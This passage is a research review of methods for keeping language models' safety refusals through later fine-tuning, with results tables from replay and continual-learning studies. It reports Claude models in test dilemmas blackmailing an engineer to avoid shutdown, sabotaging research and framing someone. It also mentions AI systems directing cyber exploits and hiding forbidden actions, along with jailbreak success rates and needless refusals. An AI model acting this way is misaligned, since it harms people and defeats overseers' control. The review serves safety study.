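Repetition should help most with images learned at an intermediate speed, because the network will probably remember the fastest-learned images anyway and forget the slowest-learned ones even if they are repeated. The researchers choose the two percentages by trying several combinations on a substitute for the next task. In this substitute, the network predicts how far each old image has been rotated, so no new data is needed.

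They compared Goldilocks with random sampling and several other methods, including herding, which favors typical images, and GSS, which tends to favor slowly learned ones. The table gives average accuracy over both tasks, in percent.

| Dataset and size of store | Random | Herding | GSS | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 percent | 87.7 | 88.4 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 percent | 95.0 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
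| CIFAR-100, 4 percent | 69.0 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 percent | 79.2 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Goldilocks beat random sampling by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Typical images helped when the store was small, and slowly learned ones helped when it was large. The paper's text recommends favoring quickly learned images in a small store, but two of its figure captions recommend removing more of them. The results for herding and GSS support the recommendation in the text.

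The researchers tested only images and measured average accuracy, so the effect on rare refusals is an inference. Suppose a developer has 1,000 refusal examples, and the model learns the 40 from unusual contexts more slowly than all the others. Discarding the slowest 10 percent keeps all 40 out of the Goldilocks store, whereas a random store of 100 examples would include about four of them. Average safety might improve while the model gets no more practice on the rarest refusals.

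Discarding slow examples can also help, because some may be mislabelled. But many are worth keeping, as Maini and colleagues found when they removed late-learned images. A developer could rank examples separately within each language or topic, which would keep some from every context. The rankings would be crude, however, because language models often train on safety data for only a few epochs, and after three epochs learning speed can take only four values.

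### Choosing by response and topic

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tests how to choose safety examples for language models. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483. They first added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests improved safety more than safe answers to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals or ordinary helpful answers did.

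They then had a language model label the pool by category of harm, and compared random sampling with six other methods. One drew equally from every category, another did the same but used only refusals of harmful requests, and a third took the most typical examples in each category. For random sampling and these three methods, the table shows the percentage of unsafe answers the models gave to SALAD-Bench requests that had been reworded to get past a model's safety training. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58 percent.

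| Safety examples added | Random | Equal by category | Equal by category, refusals only | Most typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The number of examples mattered more than the method of choosing them. Judging by the trend in the table, 150 refusals spread evenly across categories worked about as well as 200 random ones would have. With 1,000 examples, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point. The abstract reports a 41 percent reduction in harmfulness from 0.05 percent more data, but that matches the result for 100 added examples, which are 0.5 percent of 20,000.

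Typical examples did well in small numbers, but sets of 250 or more did worse than random ones. Herding showed a similar pattern with images. Once a model has trained on the typical cases, more examples like them probably teach it little. Each result for typical examples comes from a single run, while those for random sampling are averages of ten.

Drawing equally from each category gives rare topics a larger share, which is close to what one would do based on the claim about rare refusals. But the study reports only averages over all topics, so it doesn't show whether the rare topics improved. The main results also seem to come from the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training. If so, they show how well the examples taught refusals more than how well they preserved them. The researchers repeated the comparison with two chat models. When they added 100 examples, choosing refusals evenly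 across categories instead of at random lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5.

### Replay and its alternatives

Adding these examples during fine-tuning works differently from adding them beforehand. Suppose that in the toy model, a fraction q of the later training data shows the old behavior. Its margin then changes at a rate of

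q / (1 + eᵐ) − 0.01 per step.

The first term grows as the margin shrinks, so replay has more effect as the behavior weakens. If q is 0.05, the margin stops falling at about 1.39, and the model never loses the behavior. The threshold is 0.02, where the margin settles at zero. If q is 0.01, the rare behavior in the example lasts 268 steps, compared with 184 without replay. Enough replay therefore prevents the loss, while extra examples in the original training only postpone it. Replay requires control over the later training, which a company has if it fine-tunes models for its customers but not if it publishes them for anyone to modify.

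In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared six methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. They first trained Llama-2-7B for safety on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on film reviews, programming tasks or GSM8K's mathematics problems. The methods that stored safety examples used 250 when the new task was reviews or mathematics and 500 when it was programming, equal to 5 percent of the new data.

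Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss,

½ λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ,safe is its value after safety training, and Fᵢ estimates how much safety depends on it. The penalty discourages changes to important parameters without using any stored examples.

A-GEM computes two gradients at each step, g for the new task and s for the stored refusals. If their inner product is negative, the update would damage the refusals, so the method replaces g with

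g − (g·s / |s|²) s

The new gradient is orthogonal to s. For a small step, it therefore leaves the average loss on the stored refusals unchanged.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores each refusal and the scores that the safe model gave to every possible token. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared difference between the current scores and the stored ones. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so DER in effect pulls the model's margins back toward their earlier values. Ordinary replay, by contrast, has little effect on a refusal until its margin is small.

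The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on each task, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Method | After mathematics | After reviews | After programming | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| MagMax, which merges models after training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
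| LwF, which keeps internal activity close to the safe model's | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Refresh Learning, which adds an unlearning step to replay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The three methods that used stored safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2 percent on every task, but lowered mathematics scores by two or three points. Refresh Learning also lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 95.4 to 87.3 percent.

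Plain mixing of safety examples into the fine-tuning data may achieve most of DER's benefit. Alssum and colleagues tested plain mixing only in a harder setting, where 10 percent of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rates were 76.7 to 86.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.8 to 7.2 percent with plain mixing, and 1.7 to 5.9 percent with DER. The store of safety examples could also be small. In what appears to be the same setting, DER's attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics was 2.3 percent with 250 stored examples and 3.5 percent with 50.

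A small random store could easily miss a rare context. If 10 of the 5,000 refusals came from such a context, a random store of 250 would have about a 60 percent chance of including none of them, and a store of 50 about a 90 percent chance. The store would need examples from the rare context if fine-tuning weakened refusals there specifically. If fine-tuning mostly weakened a general tendency to refuse, the omission wouldn't matter, because training on any refusal would help to preserve that tendency. The tests covered only standard harmful requests, so they can't show which of these happens.

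Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning, since as few as ten safety examples have restored lost refusals. With replay, though, the model doesn't have to become unsafe first.

### Teaching the reasons

Replay can preserve only what a model has already learned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes models that had never fully learned to behave safely as agents. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of conversations without tools. The company then tested the models as agents in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which left the models to fall back on what pretraining had taught them about how AI systems behave.

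The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
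| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every response in the second row showed the right action, but training on them had only a small effect. The researchers got the responses with ethical reasoning by instructing the model to consider its role and avoid deception. They then removed the instruction before training on its responses. The reasoning was part of the visible answer because they had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

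The advice data differed much more from the tests. In each example, a user described a dilemma in an ordinary chat, and the assistant gave advice without using tools or taking action. This small dataset matched one 28 times its size. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on examples that resemble a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

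The experiment doesn't fully isolate the value of giving reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehavior rose to 19 percent, even though the responses still gave advice on the same dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways besides adding reasons.

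Varying the setting also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary safety conversations, without changing the users' messages. Models trained with these additions improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were never useful for the request. A developer could use this method to make a rare setting more common in training without writing new harmful requests.

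Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which would have reinforced what the documents taught, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefits would survive fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

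Seven months later, Anthropic published a more pessimistic assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*. In it, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so they evidently didn't solve the problem in general. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier study found that training on dilemmas like the tests carried over poorly, while the advice data, the documents and the stories carried over well. A developer can't assume that examples with reasons will cover a rare context, and would still need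 to test the model there.

### Needless refusals and matched examples

More refusal data can make a model decline harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that such refusals became more common as the researchers added safety examples, while the gains in safety shrank. Alssum and colleagues tested for these refusals using harmless requests that sound dangerous. When the training data included some harmful examples, models fine-tuned with DER refused 8.9 to 16.1 percent of these requests, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The 1 percent figure is a poor baseline because those models answered almost anything, and the paper doesn't give the rate before fine-tuning. The stored examples that DER replayed were all refusals, although half of the original safety data consisted of harmless requests with answers. Replaying some of those as well might have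 reduced the unnecessary refusals.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and retrieving documents, and a model may learn to refuse because of those details. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in a training set to remove only the harm. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests before safety training. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71.4 percent when the training also included ordinary instructions with answers. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests to share fewer details with the originals, the model trained on both refused 45.4 percent.

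Their remedy is to train on the rewritten requests with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, using the same refusal data in both cases. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
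| Harmless requests that sound dangerous refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success rate on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success rate on HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples prevented many needless refusals but slightly increased harmful answers. According to the paper's text, needless refusals fell below their original level, but most of its figures show them well above it. The comparison with Alpaca also makes the method look too good, because a model that refuses nearly every school mathematics problem is unusable, and other studies have trained models on refusals and ordinary instructions without such extreme results. The researchers' comparison with harmless examples that resembled the harmful requests less closely is a better test of matching. With these, the model refused 54.6 to 60.3 percent of ordinary chat requests, compared with 21.1 percent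 for the matched examples, though it also gave fewer harmful answers.

Matching refusals with harmless requests from the same context is probably most important when the context is rare. If every Khmer example in the safety data is a refusal, a model could learn to refuse any request in Khmer. Part of the budget for a rare context would therefore have to go to harmless requests, leaving less for refusals.

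Xue and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models further, so they didn't test whether matched examples make refusals last longer. Matched examples might help, because a refusal that depends on the harm in a request rather than its other details has less in common with the ordinary requests in later training data. The order of training would probably matter. A model that trains on a refusal and its harmless match together has to learn what distinguishes them. But if the model sees the harmless match only later, without the refusal, learning to answer it could weaken the refusal, just as correctly labelled images make a network forget a mislabelled one.
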